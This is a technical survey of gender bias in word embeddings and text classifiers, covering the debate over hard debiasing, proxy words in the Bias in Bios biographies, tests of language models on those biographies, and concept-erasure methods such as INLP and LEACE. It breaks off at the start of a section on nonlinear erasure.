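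The effect size is also purely relative. If men's names lean towards career words by 0.3 and women's names by 0.1, the WEAT result is still read as linking women's names with family. Each name's association is an average over several words, so the final test doesn't account for how widely the individual cosines vary. In *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024) argue that this produces false confidence. They recommend analysing the individual cosines and adding neutral words for comparison.

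WEAT is still in use despite this. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular test for bias in word vectors, and *ML-EAT* (2024) proposes a version with several levels of detail instead of a single score. Gonen and Goldberg's argument doesn't depend on WEAT, since their other experiments don't use it.

### Does the conclusion follow?

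Their argument has three premises.

1. Debiasing removes a neutral word's projection on the gender direction but leaves most of its similarities to other neutral words as they were.
2. Those similarities are enough to tell which words used to be male and which female.
3. A classifier can learn from any regularity in the vectors, including similarities between neutral words.

So a projection of zero doesn't guarantee that a classifier will ignore gender. Gonen and Goldberg describe the direction as a way to measure a word's gender association, but not as what determines it. They dismiss analogies like the one about programmers and homemakers as "party tricks". They worry more about a program that learns from an employer's past decisions to prefer men. Even if nobody tells it the applicants' gender, it can favor applications that contain stereotypically male words.

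The arithmetic of the dot product supports the first premise, and the experiments support the second. The third is plausible, but Gonen and Goldberg didn't train a classifier for any practical task, so they showed that discrimination was possible but didn't document a case of it.

The problem was also not entirely new. In the longer version of their paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues had already described "indirect bias", in which two neutral words are close because of gender. "Receptionist", for instance, was much closer to "softball" than to "football". They measured it as the share of a similarity that disappears when the gender direction is removed from both words:

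$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{\vec w\cdot\vec v-\cos(\vec w_\perp,\vec v_\perp)}{\vec w\cdot\vec v}$$

Here $\vec w_\perp$ is the part of a word's vector outside the gender direction. For "receptionist" and "softball", β was 67%. After hard debiasing, β is zero for every pair of neutral words because they have no gender component left to remove. It is also almost zero for the invented nurse and hairdresser, even before debiasing, since their cosine stays at 0.98. So β can't detect the kind of similarity that Gonen and Goldberg found.

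One of the stated aims of hard debiasing was to reduce gender associations among neutral words, but the evidence that it did so was a single example. Before debiasing, the occupations at the softball end of a line from softball to football included receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. Afterwards, the top three were pitcher, infielder and major leaguer. Gonen and Goldberg tested thousands of words and found that this improvement was far from typical.

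#### Stereotype or topic?

A more serious objection is that words can cluster for good reasons. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but are similar because of what they mean. The same objection applies to the extreme words in Gonen and Goldberg's first experiment. The male ones included "rookie", "training camp", "teammates" and "knee surgery", and the female ones included "bra", "breastfeeding", "diets" and "sew". An algorithm that separated sports news from articles on clothes and motherhood would match the gender labels well without using gender.

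The 92.5% therefore does not measure how much bias remains, because some of the clustering comes from legitimate similarities between words. A method that brought the figure down to 50% might have to destroy those similarities. To separate them from bias, "Lipstick on a Pig" would have needed a comparison, such as vectors trained on text that covered men's and women's sport equally.

Where a cluster comes from matters less to a recruiter, however. If past decisions favoured men, a classifier may learn to give higher scores for "teammates" and then for words near it, and women will lose out even though the similarity between those words is reasonable. The objection limits what we can conclude from the experiments about stereotypes in the vectors, but the warning about proxies still holds.

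#### A task where debiasing helped

Some downstream evidence already existed when Gonen and Goldberg wrote. Zhao and colleagues had used each set of vectors to train a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and had tested each program on WinoBias. Half the test sentences fit a stereotype, such as one where a CEO gives a receptionist a raise "because he is generous", and the other half use the opposite pronoun. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and true positive rate.

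| Vectors | Stereotypical sentences | Pronoun swapped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GloVe | 76.2 | 46.0 | 30.2 |
| Hard-debiased | 70.6 | 54.9 | 15.7 |
| Gender-neutral | 72.4 | 51.9 | 20.5 |
| Gender-neutral, last number dropped | 70.0 | 53.9 | 16.1 |

Hard debiasing roughly halved the gap, which is evidence that its effect was not only cosmetic. The later audit found many flawed sentences in WinoBias, but all four sets of vectors were tested on the same sentences.

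One would also expect hard debiasing to do best on this task, because the program has to link "he" or "she" to an occupation and the method equalizes closeness to those two words. It would help much less with a classifier that reads job applications without pronouns. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* left projection methods out of its experiments on the expectation that they would change WEAT scores without changing downstream bias. Zhao and colleagues' results contradict that expectation for pronouns, though not necessarily for other tasks.

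### Later repairs

One response was that hard debiasing hadn't removed enough. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that subtracting a projection can be equivalent to training on unbiased text, but only for the word pairs used to define the bias, and only if the vectors reproduce the word statistics perfectly. For example, a word made neutral between "man" and "woman" may not be neutral between "policeman" and "policewoman". The proof also requires that the vectors not be rescaled and that every direction the pairs span be removed, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues rescaled the vectors first and removed one direction.

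Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the clusters may survive because the list of pairs is short, but this is probably only part of the reason. In the three-number example, gender is completely gone from the first number, and "nurse" and "hairdresser" are still close because of the second.

Wang and colleagues blamed word frequency for distorting the gender direction. To test this, they added extra copies of sentences containing "boy" to the training text and trained GloVe again. The length of the difference between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". Their method, Double-Hard Debias, removes one additional direction, thought to reflect frequency, before applying hard debiasing. They repeated Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test with 500 male and 500 female words:

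| | Original | Hard-debiased | Double-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 100% | 62.1% | 55.5% |
| Word2vec | 99.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |

These figures are close to the 50% expected by chance, but Wang and colleagues chose the extra direction by trying candidates and keeping the one that scored lowest on this same clustering test. A good result was therefore almost guaranteed, so it is weak evidence that the gender information is gone. On WEAT, which played no part in the choice, the effect size for career and family in GloVe was 1.53, almost the same as the 1.55 after ordinary hard debiasing.

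The pronoun task also played no part in the choice, and the method did much better on it. On the harder WinoBias sentences, the gap was 29.0 points with ordinary GloVe, 19.7 after hard debiasing and 7.7 after double-hard debiasing. Scores on the stereotypical sentences fell by 11.7 points and scores on the others rose by 10.1, so the average hardly moved. Double-Hard Debias seems to be a real improvement for this task, though it is less thorough than the clustering figures suggest.

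In the same rerun, Wang and colleagues got 74.3% for hard-debiased word2vec, where Gonen and Goldberg had 92.5%. For gender-neutral GloVe, Wang and colleagues got the higher figure, 100% against 85.6%. They did not rescale the vectors before hard debiasing, which may explain some of the first difference. All four figures are well above chance, so the finding that gender information survives debiasing holds up, but how much survives depends on details of the procedure.

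Other researchers changed the training text. One method, described in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020), swaps words such as "he" and "she" or "mother" and "father" with a probability of one half before training, so that "nurse" appears near "he" about as often as near "she". This addresses the source of the association instead of one direction in the finished vectors, but it can't separate words that share a topic, and it requires retraining the vectors. *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embedding with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* (2020) notes that retraining on a large collection of text can be difficult and expensive. Repairs to finished vectors therefore remained attractive. Later concept erasure methods remove whatever directions a trained classifier can use to predict gender, without a list of word pairs.

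## Deleting gender from biographies and what remains

Instead of changing the word vectors, a recruiter who wants a classifier to ignore gender can delete from the text names, pronouns and other words that reveal it. The classifier's decisions can still depend on gender, because the remaining words carry some of the same information. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare deletion to the curtain that orchestras use for "blind" auditions, where they often also roll out a carpet because the jury can hear the candidates' shoes.

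### What makes a word a proxy

Definitions of "proxy" differ. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) breaks them into parts, two of which matter most here. Capacity is how well a feature predicts the protected attribute. Use means that the feature affects the classifier's output. "Ballet" has capacity if women mention it more often than men, and a classifier uses it if adding the word to a biography changes the score. If capacity alone were enough, an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and call almost any feature a proxy, because so many correlate with gender at least weakly.

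Deleting an attribute such as gender can itself cause a classifier to use a proxy for it, which Tschantz calls substitution. In a hypothetical example, a classifier distinguishes surgeons from physicians, and the word "mother" appears in 30% of women's biographies and 5% of men's, whatever their job, so the classifier could use the word as a proxy for gender.

| | Surgeons | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
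| Women | 200 | 600 |
| Men | 800 | 400 |
| Women's biographies with "mother" | 60 | 180 |
| Men's biographies with "mother" | 40 | 20 |
| All biographies with "mother" | 100 | 200 |

When the classifier has access to pronouns, the word "mother" doesn't help it distinguish surgeons from physicians, because among people of the same gender the word is equally common in both jobs. Without pronouns, the word does help, because a biography containing it is twice as likely to be a physician's as a surgeon's. Training will therefore make the word count against "surgeon". Real biographies contain many such words, and a classifier can add up their small effects.

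Some definitions also depend on why a feature is useful. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), a proxy is an observable quantity that correlates with the protected attribute and should not affect the prediction, so someone has to judge which words a classifier may use. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) describes a legal definition by Prince and Schwarcz, which requires that the feature be predictive because of its link with the protected attribute. "Mother" fits this definition because it helps to identify physicians only through gender. "Orthopaedic" predicts "surgeon" through the work itself, so using it would not be proxy discrimination, though it might still be indirect discrimination if the word is more common in men's biographies.

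### The classifiers and the compounding theorem

To build *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga and colleagues searched sixteen crawls of the web from 2014 to 2018 for lines that began with a name, followed by "is a" and a job title. The biographies they found have a median length of 72 words. Other researchers have since used the collection to test concept erasure and to fine-tune language models.

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier. Two were logistic regressions, one on bags of words and one on averaged word vectors. The third was a recurrent neural network, which processes the words in order and learns how much weight, or "attention", to give each one. They trained each kind once on the full text and once after deleting the person's first name and eleven words: he, she, her, his, him, hers, himself, herself, mr, mrs and ms.

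With the full text, the classifiers tended to have a lower true positive rate (TPR) for whichever gender was the minority in an occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that such a gap compounds the imbalance. If women are a minority in an occupation and have a lower TPR than men, they make up an even smaller share of the people the classifier correctly identifies than of the occupation itself.

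The proof is short. Let π be women's share of an occupation with *N* people. The classifier finds π*N* × TPR(women) of the women and (1 − π)*N* × TPR(men) of the men. Dividing the first number by the second gives

$$\frac{\text{women found}}{\text{men found}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\text{TPR(women)}}{\text{TPR(men)}}$$

The first fraction on the right is the ratio of women to men in the occupation. The second is below 1 whenever women have the lower TPR, so the ratio among the people found must be lower than the ratio in the occupation.

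Of every 1,000 surgeons in the test data, for example, 146 are women. The bag-of-words classifier correctly identifies about 80 of these women (54.5%) and about 606 of the 854 men (71%), so women's share falls from 14.6% of all surgeons to 11.6% of those correctly identified.

The algebra also holds when women are the majority, but then a lower TPR for women makes the group more balanced, at least at first. The theorem covers only correct identifications, whereas a recruiter's list also contains false positives, which could raise or lower the share of women.

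De-Arteaga and colleagues connect the theorem to a principle from political philosophy, that it is wrong to harm people through actions that build on an earlier injustice and make it worse. The principle applies only where past discrimination caused the imbalance, though the theorem holds whatever the cause.

They also simulated ten rounds of screening, in which the people found in one round became the candidates for the next. For each round, they estimated the TPR gap from the current gender balance, using a straight line fitted to the recurrent network's results. The minority's share kept shrinking. In a simpler calculation that holds surgeons' TPRs at 54.5% for women and 71% for men, each round multiplies the ratio of women to men by 0.77, so women's share falls from 14.6% to 4.4% after five rounds and 1.2% after ten.

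The imbalance does not always grow with each round of screening. If the same classifier screens the same biographies twice, it finds the same people both times. For the imbalance to keep growing, each round needs new biographies or a different classifier with a similar gap. That could happen if today's hiring affects who enters the occupation later.

### What deletion changed

Deleting names and pronouns reduced the gaps in true positive rate (TPR) between women and men and left accuracy roughly the same. But some occupations still had very large gaps, and the gap still correlated with the share of women in an occupation. The table gives this correlation across occupations, with the gap measured as women's TPR minus men's.

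| | Full text | Names and pronouns deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

These figures show that the remaining gaps still tended to disadvantage the minority gender, so deletion doesn't stop the compounding. They don't measure how much the gaps shrank, because halving every gap would leave the correlation unchanged.

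De-Arteaga and colleagues then tried to predict gender from the remaining text. They used 21 of the 28 occupations and trained on the biographies of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each, so that occupation alone could not predict gender. A bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and a recurrent network 68.2%. If men's and women's biographies within an occupation had differed only in the deleted words, neither could have done better than 50%. Both classifiers were wrong too often to be a good way to identify one person's gender, but a weak signal across thousands of biographies is enough to produce a gap. Too many words correlate with gender for it to be feasible to delete them all.

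#### Swapping the pronouns

To test how much the classifiers relied on explicit gender words when they were available, the researchers removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the pronouns and titles. This changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of biographies when the classifier used bags of words, 12.2% when it used averaged word vectors and 4.6% when it was a recurrent network. Even the lowest figure is about 4,600 of the 99,335 test biographies. Some of these changes may come from removing the names rather than swapping the pronouns.

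The mistakes followed stereotypes. The bag-of-words classifier labelled some female surgeons "physician" and some male paralegals "attorney", and got them right only after the swap. The most common case was female rappers labelled "model", at 14.7%. This is probably a percentage of all female rappers, and the figures for other occupations probably work the same way. The formula in *Bias in Bios* instead gives a percentage of the female rappers recognised only after the swap. Under that formula, the percentages for male yoga teachers would add up to 100% across at most 27 wrong labels, so the largest would be at least 3.7%, but it is 3.3%.

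Swapping the pronouns in a biography shows what the classifier would do with the same text and different pronouns. But if the person had been the other gender, the rest of the biography might have been different too, so a swap can't show what would have happened in that case or detect proxies for gender in the text.

#### Attention to "women"

The recurrent network's attention weights offer some evidence about proxies. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the network they had trained to predict gender gave the most weight to "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". They then checked how much weight the occupation classifiers gave these words. The classifier trained without names and pronouns gave "women" more weight in every occupation than the one trained with them, as we would expect if it used other gendered words in place of the deleted ones.

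The same classifier also gave a lot of weight to "she" when the researchers left pronouns in the test biographies, even though the word never appeared in its training text. This is probably because the vector for "she" is close to the vectors for words like "woman", which the classifier had learned to use. Anyone who deletes pronouns from the training text should therefore delete them from new biographies too.

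Attention weights are only suggestive, because they measure how much a word matters but not which occupation it favors. "Women" also received some attention even in occupations with hardly any gap. Deleting "women" and counting how many labels changed would be a more direct test.

### Proxies or specialisation?

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two explanations for the gender differences that remain. Men and women may describe the same work differently, or they may specialise in different work within an occupation. If specialisation fully explains the differences, the classifier may simply be bad at recognising some specialties in which women are common.

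The explanation matters little to a female surgeon who is left off the list. A paediatric surgeon is a surgeon, so the classifier has made a mistake either way. But the best remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is specialisation, deleting "paediatric" would remove useful evidence, and adding more paediatric surgeons to the training data would be better. If the cause is style, the classifier can ignore the stylistic words and lose little useful evidence.

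The dataset can't settle the question because it records job titles but not specialties. If it recorded specialties, a researcher could compare the TPRs of male and female paediatric surgeons, and a difference in specialty couldn't explain any gap between them.

Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norm Bias*, found that how feminine a biography sounds can partly substitute for explicit gender. They trained a program on the same biographies, without names and pronouns, to score how feminine each one sounded. Among women in male-dominated occupations, those with more masculine-sounding biographies tended to get higher classifier scores for their real occupation. In female-dominated occupations, the pattern was reversed. To check whether this was due to the work itself, they built a second femininity score that left out words typical of the occupation, meaning words significantly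 more common in it among both women and men. The table gives the correlation between women's share of an occupation and how strongly its classifier favoured feminine-sounding biographies.

| Occupation classifier | Femininity score from all words | Without words typical of the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.46 | −0.04 |

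A good part of the association survived for the two simpler classifiers, which counts against specialisation as the full explanation, but it disappeared for BERT. Even the 0.60 doesn't prove that style matters, because the occupation classifier was still given every word. Women who write in a more feminine way may also be more likely to work in certain specialties, and the classifier could be using the specialty.

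*Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) provides better evidence, from 709,000 real résumés of applicants to eight US technology firms. The researchers paired men with women who had the same level of degree and field of study, similar skills and job titles, and experience within two years of each other. Before matching, a gender classifier given the résumés of a randomly chosen man and woman could tell which was which 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Matching reduced this only to 85%, so differences in qualifications explained little of what the classifier had detected. After the researchers deleted names, gendered words and hobbies, the classifier was still right 75% of the time, and a more capable language model reached 82% on the same text. The matching was approximate, so the paired men and women may still have differed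 in specialisation.

Parasurama and Sedoc kept deleting words, starting with those that best predicted gender. The gender classifier's score was 72% after 10,000 words were deleted and 54%, close to guessing, after 40,000. But a program that predicted which applicants would be called back began to get worse once the score fell below about 70%. Hiding gender probably harms these predictions more than the results show, because Parasurama and Sedoc didn't retrain the gender classifier after each round of deletions, and a new one might have found clues that the old one didn't use. They also tried hard-debiased word vectors, which lowered the score only from 68% to 67%. This fits Gonen and Goldberg's finding that most gender information survives that method.

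To hold qualifications fixed, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, combined 30 real, anonymous job-seeker profiles with 40 names and had language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, write a German résumé for every combination. They then deleted the names and made gendered job titles neutral. A simple classifier could still reliably tell whether a résumé had been written for a man or a woman, mostly from choices between neutral words with the same meaning. Real differences in specialisation can't explain this, because every profile was paired with every name. However, the models were also told to fill gaps in the profiles with realistic assumptions, so they may have invented somewhat different careers for men and women. The experiment shows that style can reveal gender when qualifications are equal, but it is weaker evidence about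 people's own writing because language models wrote the résumés.

### What the dataset leaves out

Some of the biographies may not have been written by the people they describe. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not check this, so a third possible explanation is that other people write differently about men and women.

The labels are also simpler than people's careers. If the biography of a surgeon who teaches at a university begins "is a professor", a classifier that answers "surgeon" will be marked wrong. People with online biographies also differ from the workforce as a whole. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this is unlikely to undermine their findings. That is reasonable as a claim that the gaps exist, but their size could be quite different in job applications.

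The dataset leaves out nonbinary people, so to study them, Cheng and colleagues searched for biographies with pronouns such as "they" and "xe". They found 21 biographies of nonbinary professors, too few for a statistically significant result, and no more than 20 for any other occupation.

### Language models on the same biographies

Recent tests on these biographies have mostly used small open-weight models, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) took 270 biographies per occupation without names or pronouns, inserted each of 470 first names, and asked four models for the person's occupation. Every name appeared in the same biographies, so neither specialisation nor writing style can explain the differences. The more typically female the name, the more often Llama-3.1-8B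 recognised dietitians (a correlation of 0.68) and the less often it recognised pastors (−0.55). In one case, it labelled a nutrition coach "personal trainer" under the names Hunter and Dakota, but "dietitian" under Bonnie. The name changed the answer even though the text mentioned "becoming a new mom". Deleting names therefore removes an influence on these models' answers.

Large gaps also remain in some occupations. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* reports that Llama-3.1 had an overall TPR gap of 6 points on a smaller version of the dataset, but a root mean square gap of 28.5 points across occupations. Some of the 28.5-point gap may be due to chance if the smaller version has few men or women in certain occupations. One debiasing method reduced the overall gap to 5.7 points but raised the root mean square gap to 30.4.

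Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, prompted 16 models with 30,000 of the biographies, and the most accurate one predicted the right occupation 74.6% of the time. Across the models, the mix of predicted occupations differed between men and women by 13% to 29%, where 0% would mean identical mixes. This measure is a form of demographic parity, which even a perfect classifier fails when the actual mix of occupations differs between men and women. The model with the smallest difference got only 28.7% of the occupations right.

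One result makes deletion look almost completely effective. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models to tell attorneys from paralegals, using data in which 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women, then tested them on data with these shares reversed. The models ranked a random paralegal and a random attorney correctly only 27% of the time, much worse than guessing. After Claude Opus removed all references to gender from the test biographies, their accuracy on these pairs rose to 92%, close to the 94% for models fine-tuned on balanced data.

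However, the test set included only 48 men among its 291 paralegals. To get 276 "male" paralegals, the researchers had to change the names and pronouns in at least 228 women's biographies, and they did the opposite for at least 228 male attorneys. Any subtler traces of the original gender stayed in the text. These could only have improved the score, because most of the paralegals were originally women and most of the attorneys men, as in the training data. The test therefore shows only that deletion works well against names and pronouns.

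## Erasing an attribute from a model's internal representations

Gonen and Goldberg's classifier recovered the original gender association of nearly nine in ten words from hard-debiased vectors. Concept erasure starts from that kind of classifier. Researchers change the representations until a classifier trained on them can no longer predict the attribute, rather than picking a direction from word pairs and setting it to zero.

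One classifier may fail where another succeeds, so a claim of erasure has to name the predictors it covers. A representation guards an attribute against a family of predictors, such as all linear ones, if no member of the family does better than guessing from the attribute's overall frequency. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, measure the information that is left as

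$$I_V(X\to Z)=H_V(Z)-H_V(Z\mid X)$$

where *X* is the representation, *Z* the attribute and *V* the family. $H_V(Z)$ is the lowest average loss a predictor in the family can reach without the representation, and $H_V(Z\mid X)$ is the lowest it can reach with it. The loss is larger the less probability the predictor gives to the correct answer.

Whether an attribute counts as erased can depend on which family of classifiers is used to test for it. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested a simplified version of their method. Small neural networks recovered the attribute no better than chance, but a support vector machine, another nonlinear classifier, still recovered it about 80% of the time. After the researchers compressed the representation, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine,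 which showed that the information had been there before compression and the networks had only had trouble learning to use it.

### Training against an adversary

In adversarial training, two networks take the same representation as input. One predicts occupation, and the other, the adversary, predicts gender. Each training step adjusts the representation to make occupation easier to predict and, by reversing the sign of the adversary's corrections, to make gender harder to predict. If the adversary ends up doing no better than chance, gender seems to be gone from the representation.

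Elazar and Goldberg tested this approach in 2018, in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, the methods failed to remove all the information about the protected attribute. A new classifier trained on the finished representations could still recover some of it. This is probably because training only has to defeat one adversary, which must keep adjusting as the representations change, while a new classifier learns from fixed representations. Goldberg and Gonen made a similar complaint about word vectors a year later. In both cases, the method did well on the measure it had optimised.

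### Removing one direction after another

Both of them then helped develop iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an alternative published in 2020. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender and subtracts from every representation its component along the classifier's weights. That classifier can then no longer predict gender, but another might, so INLP trains a new one on the changed representations, removes its direction too, and repeats until linear classifiers do no better than chance. INLP therefore removes as many directions as its classifiers find, rather than the single direction that hard debiasing removed.

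The three invented vectors from the discussion of hard debiasing show how INLP works and what else it can remove along with gender. With gender set to zero, "nurse" was (0, 1, 0), "hairdresser" (0, 0.98, 0.20) and "engineer" (0, 0, 1). A new classifier can still separate the two stereotypically female words from "engineer" by subtracting the third number from the second. Removing the direction this classifier uses turns the vectors into (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0, 0.59, 0.59) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). The words' original gender can no longer be recovered, but "nurse" and "engineer" are now identical. In this tiny vocabulary, gender and occupation are the same distinction, so INLP can't delete one and keep the other. Real vectors leave more room to separate the two, but removing gender can still remove some information about occupation.

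### LEACE and equal averages

INLP approaches linear guardedness by trial and error. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues showed that a representation guards an attribute against all linear predictors if and only if every group has the same average representation.

If women's and men's representations have the same average, no linear predictor of gender can do better than a constant guess. Replacing each woman's representation with the women's average, and each man's with the men's average, can't increase a linear predictor's average loss under the usual loss functions. These functions are convex, so the loss at an average score is never more than the average of the losses. When the two averages are equal, the replacement gives everyone the same score, which amounts to a constant guess. If the averages differ, a predictor can beat a constant guess by giving a little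 weight to the difference.

Many changes to the representations would make the averages equal. LEACE makes the smallest one, measured by the average squared distance each representation moves:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\bar x)$$

Here $\bar x$ is the overall average. *W* rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* keeps only the part of the rescaled data that correlates with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, the formula simplifies to

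$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\bar x)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

where δ is the difference between the group averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. Every representation moves along δ, and the fraction sets how far.

Suppose each biography has two numbers. The second has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and is unrelated to gender. The first equals the second plus 1 for men, and the second minus 1 for women. Deleting the first number would equalise the averages for men and women. LEACE also equalises them, but its average squared change is half as large. It uses both numbers to calculate how much of the first is due to gender, and subtracts exactly that 1 or −1. Once a developer has fitted LEACE, it can be applied without knowing anyone's gender.

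LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to representations of face photographs from four image models. On the fitting data, a linear classifier ranked a random person with the erased attribute above a random person without it exactly 50% of the time, as guaranteed. On new photographs, linear classifiers did so 54% to 55% of the time, and neural networks 86% to 90%. Reporting the 50% as evidence of success would repeat the mistake of measuring a debiased word's projection on the gender direction, because in both cases the method fixes the result by construction.

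### How a linear classifier can still leak gender

A developer who erases gender from the representations of biographies will usually train an occupation classifier on the result. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, if no linear model can predict gender from the representations, a linear classifier that chooses between two occupations can't depend on gender. A linear classifier that chooses among more than two occupations can still depend on it.

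With two labels, a linear classifier draws one straight boundary through the representations. If its labels revealed gender, the same boundary would work as a linear gender classifier, which guardedness rules out. Ravfogel and colleagues also bound how much the labels can differ by gender. For example, if there are equal numbers of men and women and the best linear gender classifier is right 52% of the time, the shares of men and women whom any two-label linear classifier labels "surgeon" can differ by at most 4 percentage points.

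Their counterexample for more labels has four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. Put a quarter of the people at each of (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), with men in the first and third clusters and women in the other two. Both groups have the average (0, 0), so a linear model trained to predict gender will give everyone a 50% chance of being a man. Now give a classifier four occupations, with weights that point into the four quadrants. Its scores are:

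| Position and gender | Surgeon | Nurse | Professor | Dentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), man | **2** | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| (−1, 1), woman | 0 | **2** | 0 | −2 |
| (−1, −1), man | −2 | 0 | **2** | 0 |
| (1, −1), woman | 0 | −2 | 0 | **2** |

Men and women have the same average score, zero, for every occupation. But the label is the occupation with the highest score, so all the surgeons and professors on the resulting list are men, and all the nurses and dentists are women. Gender leaks into the labels because picking the highest score is not a linear step, even though the scores themselves are linear functions of the representation.

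The same four clusters show how much the two-label result depends on its assumptions. A classifier that predicts "surgeon" whenever the two numbers add up to more than 1 will select only the men at (1, 1). The same rule can be used to guess gender correctly for three people in four. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its proof covers a simplified family of predictors that can express only two levels of confidence, such as 25% and 75%, and the four clusters are not guarded against that family. But the clusters do meet LEACE's condition of equal averages, so even a two-label classifier can leak gender when that condition holds.

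Ravfogel and colleagues tested their theory on the *Bias in Bios* biographies, represented by BERT. They erased gender with R-LACE, which searches for the projection that makes gender hardest for a linear classifier to predict. Afterward, linear classifiers predicted gender at most 2 points better than guessing the majority. Ordinary classifiers for 15 random pairs of occupations then leaked little about gender. But when the researchers trained a classifier specifically to reveal gender, using four to eight labels that did not stand for occupations, its labels recovered gender perfectly. The experiment shows that R-LACE left enough information for a serious leak, but not that an ordinary 28-occupation classifier would have one.

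### Equal averages overall or within each occupation

The gap in true positive rate (TPR) compares male surgeons with female surgeons, while LEACE equalises the average representations of all men and all women. He and colleagues proved that a useful representation usually can't give both equal TPRs and equal averages.

Let $\pi_m$ and $\pi_w$ be the base rates of surgeons among men and women. Suppose that gender makes no difference to the average representation of people with the same true label: surgeons of both genders average $\mu_1$, and everyone else averages $\mu_0$. The average for all men is then $\pi_m\mu_1+(1-\pi_m)\mu_0$, and likewise for women. Subtracting one from the other gives

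$$\bar x_m-\bar x_w=(\pi_m-\pi_w)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

LEACE requires the left side to be zero, which happens only if the base rates are equal or $\mu_1=\mu_0$. In the second case, surgeons and others have the same average, so a linear model can't learn to tell them apart.

In the invented hospital data, 33.3% of the men and 7.7% of the women are surgeons. If surgeons score 0.8 on average and others 0.2, regardless of gender, men's average will be higher by 0.256 × 0.6 ≈ 0.15. A fair reader of the biographies would produce the same difference, because it comes entirely from the different shares of surgeons. Removing it while keeping surgeons 0.6 above others within each gender requires giving women scores 0.15 higher than men with the same true label, which introduces the kind of gender effect that the erasure was meant to prevent.

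He and colleagues use the term "conditional leakage" for the remaining information about the attribute that the representation reveals among people with the same true label. It can exist even when base rates match. For example, suppose half of each gender at a hospital are surgeons and the rest are nurses, and a representation is 1 for male nurses and female surgeons and 0 for everyone else. Gender can't be predicted from this number alone, but it can be determined exactly from the number and the person's occupation together.

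Their experiments used faces and chest X-rays, not text. For the X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives the percentage of random pairs of new images that classifiers ranked correctly.

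| | Before erasure | LEACE | Erasing within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 91% | 73% | 87% |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 87% | 77% | 77% |
| The same, linear classifier only | 82% | 61% | 62% |

LEACE made the diagnosis much harder for linear classifiers but left much of the tube information in place. As the formula predicts, performance fell most for patients with a tube. The linear classifier's success at distinguishing their collapsed lungs from images with neither condition fell from 95% to 61%, while for patients without a tube it fell only from 89% to 81%.

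The last column shows a variant of LEACE that equalises the group averages separately for each true label. Fitting it requires both the group label and the true label, but applying it requires neither. It recovered most of the lost accuracy but leaked about as much as LEACE, partly because only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, a small sample for estimating what to remove. On the faces, the variant clearly helped only for attributes strongly associated with the task. Another method, which subtracts the difference between the groups' overall averages, made the tube easier for a neural network to detect among images with the same diagnosis than it had been before erasure.

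The proof applies to text as much as to images. The size of the effect for biographies or comments is an open question, but it should depend on how much the base rates differ.

### Erasing what nonlinear classifiers can find

A small neural network could separate the men and women in the four quadrants perfectly. To guard against such classifiers, the whole distribution of representations has to be the same for both groups, not just the averages. Matching the whole distribution removes more information about everything else.

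In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) measured that loss for several methods on the biographies, again represented by BERT. Their own method, LEOPARD, looks for a projection under which the men's and women's representations have the same distribution, and the user chooses how many of BERT's 768 dimensions to keep. FaRM and KRaM are earlier methods that use neural networks. The last column is the root mean square of the TPR gaps across the 28 occupations.

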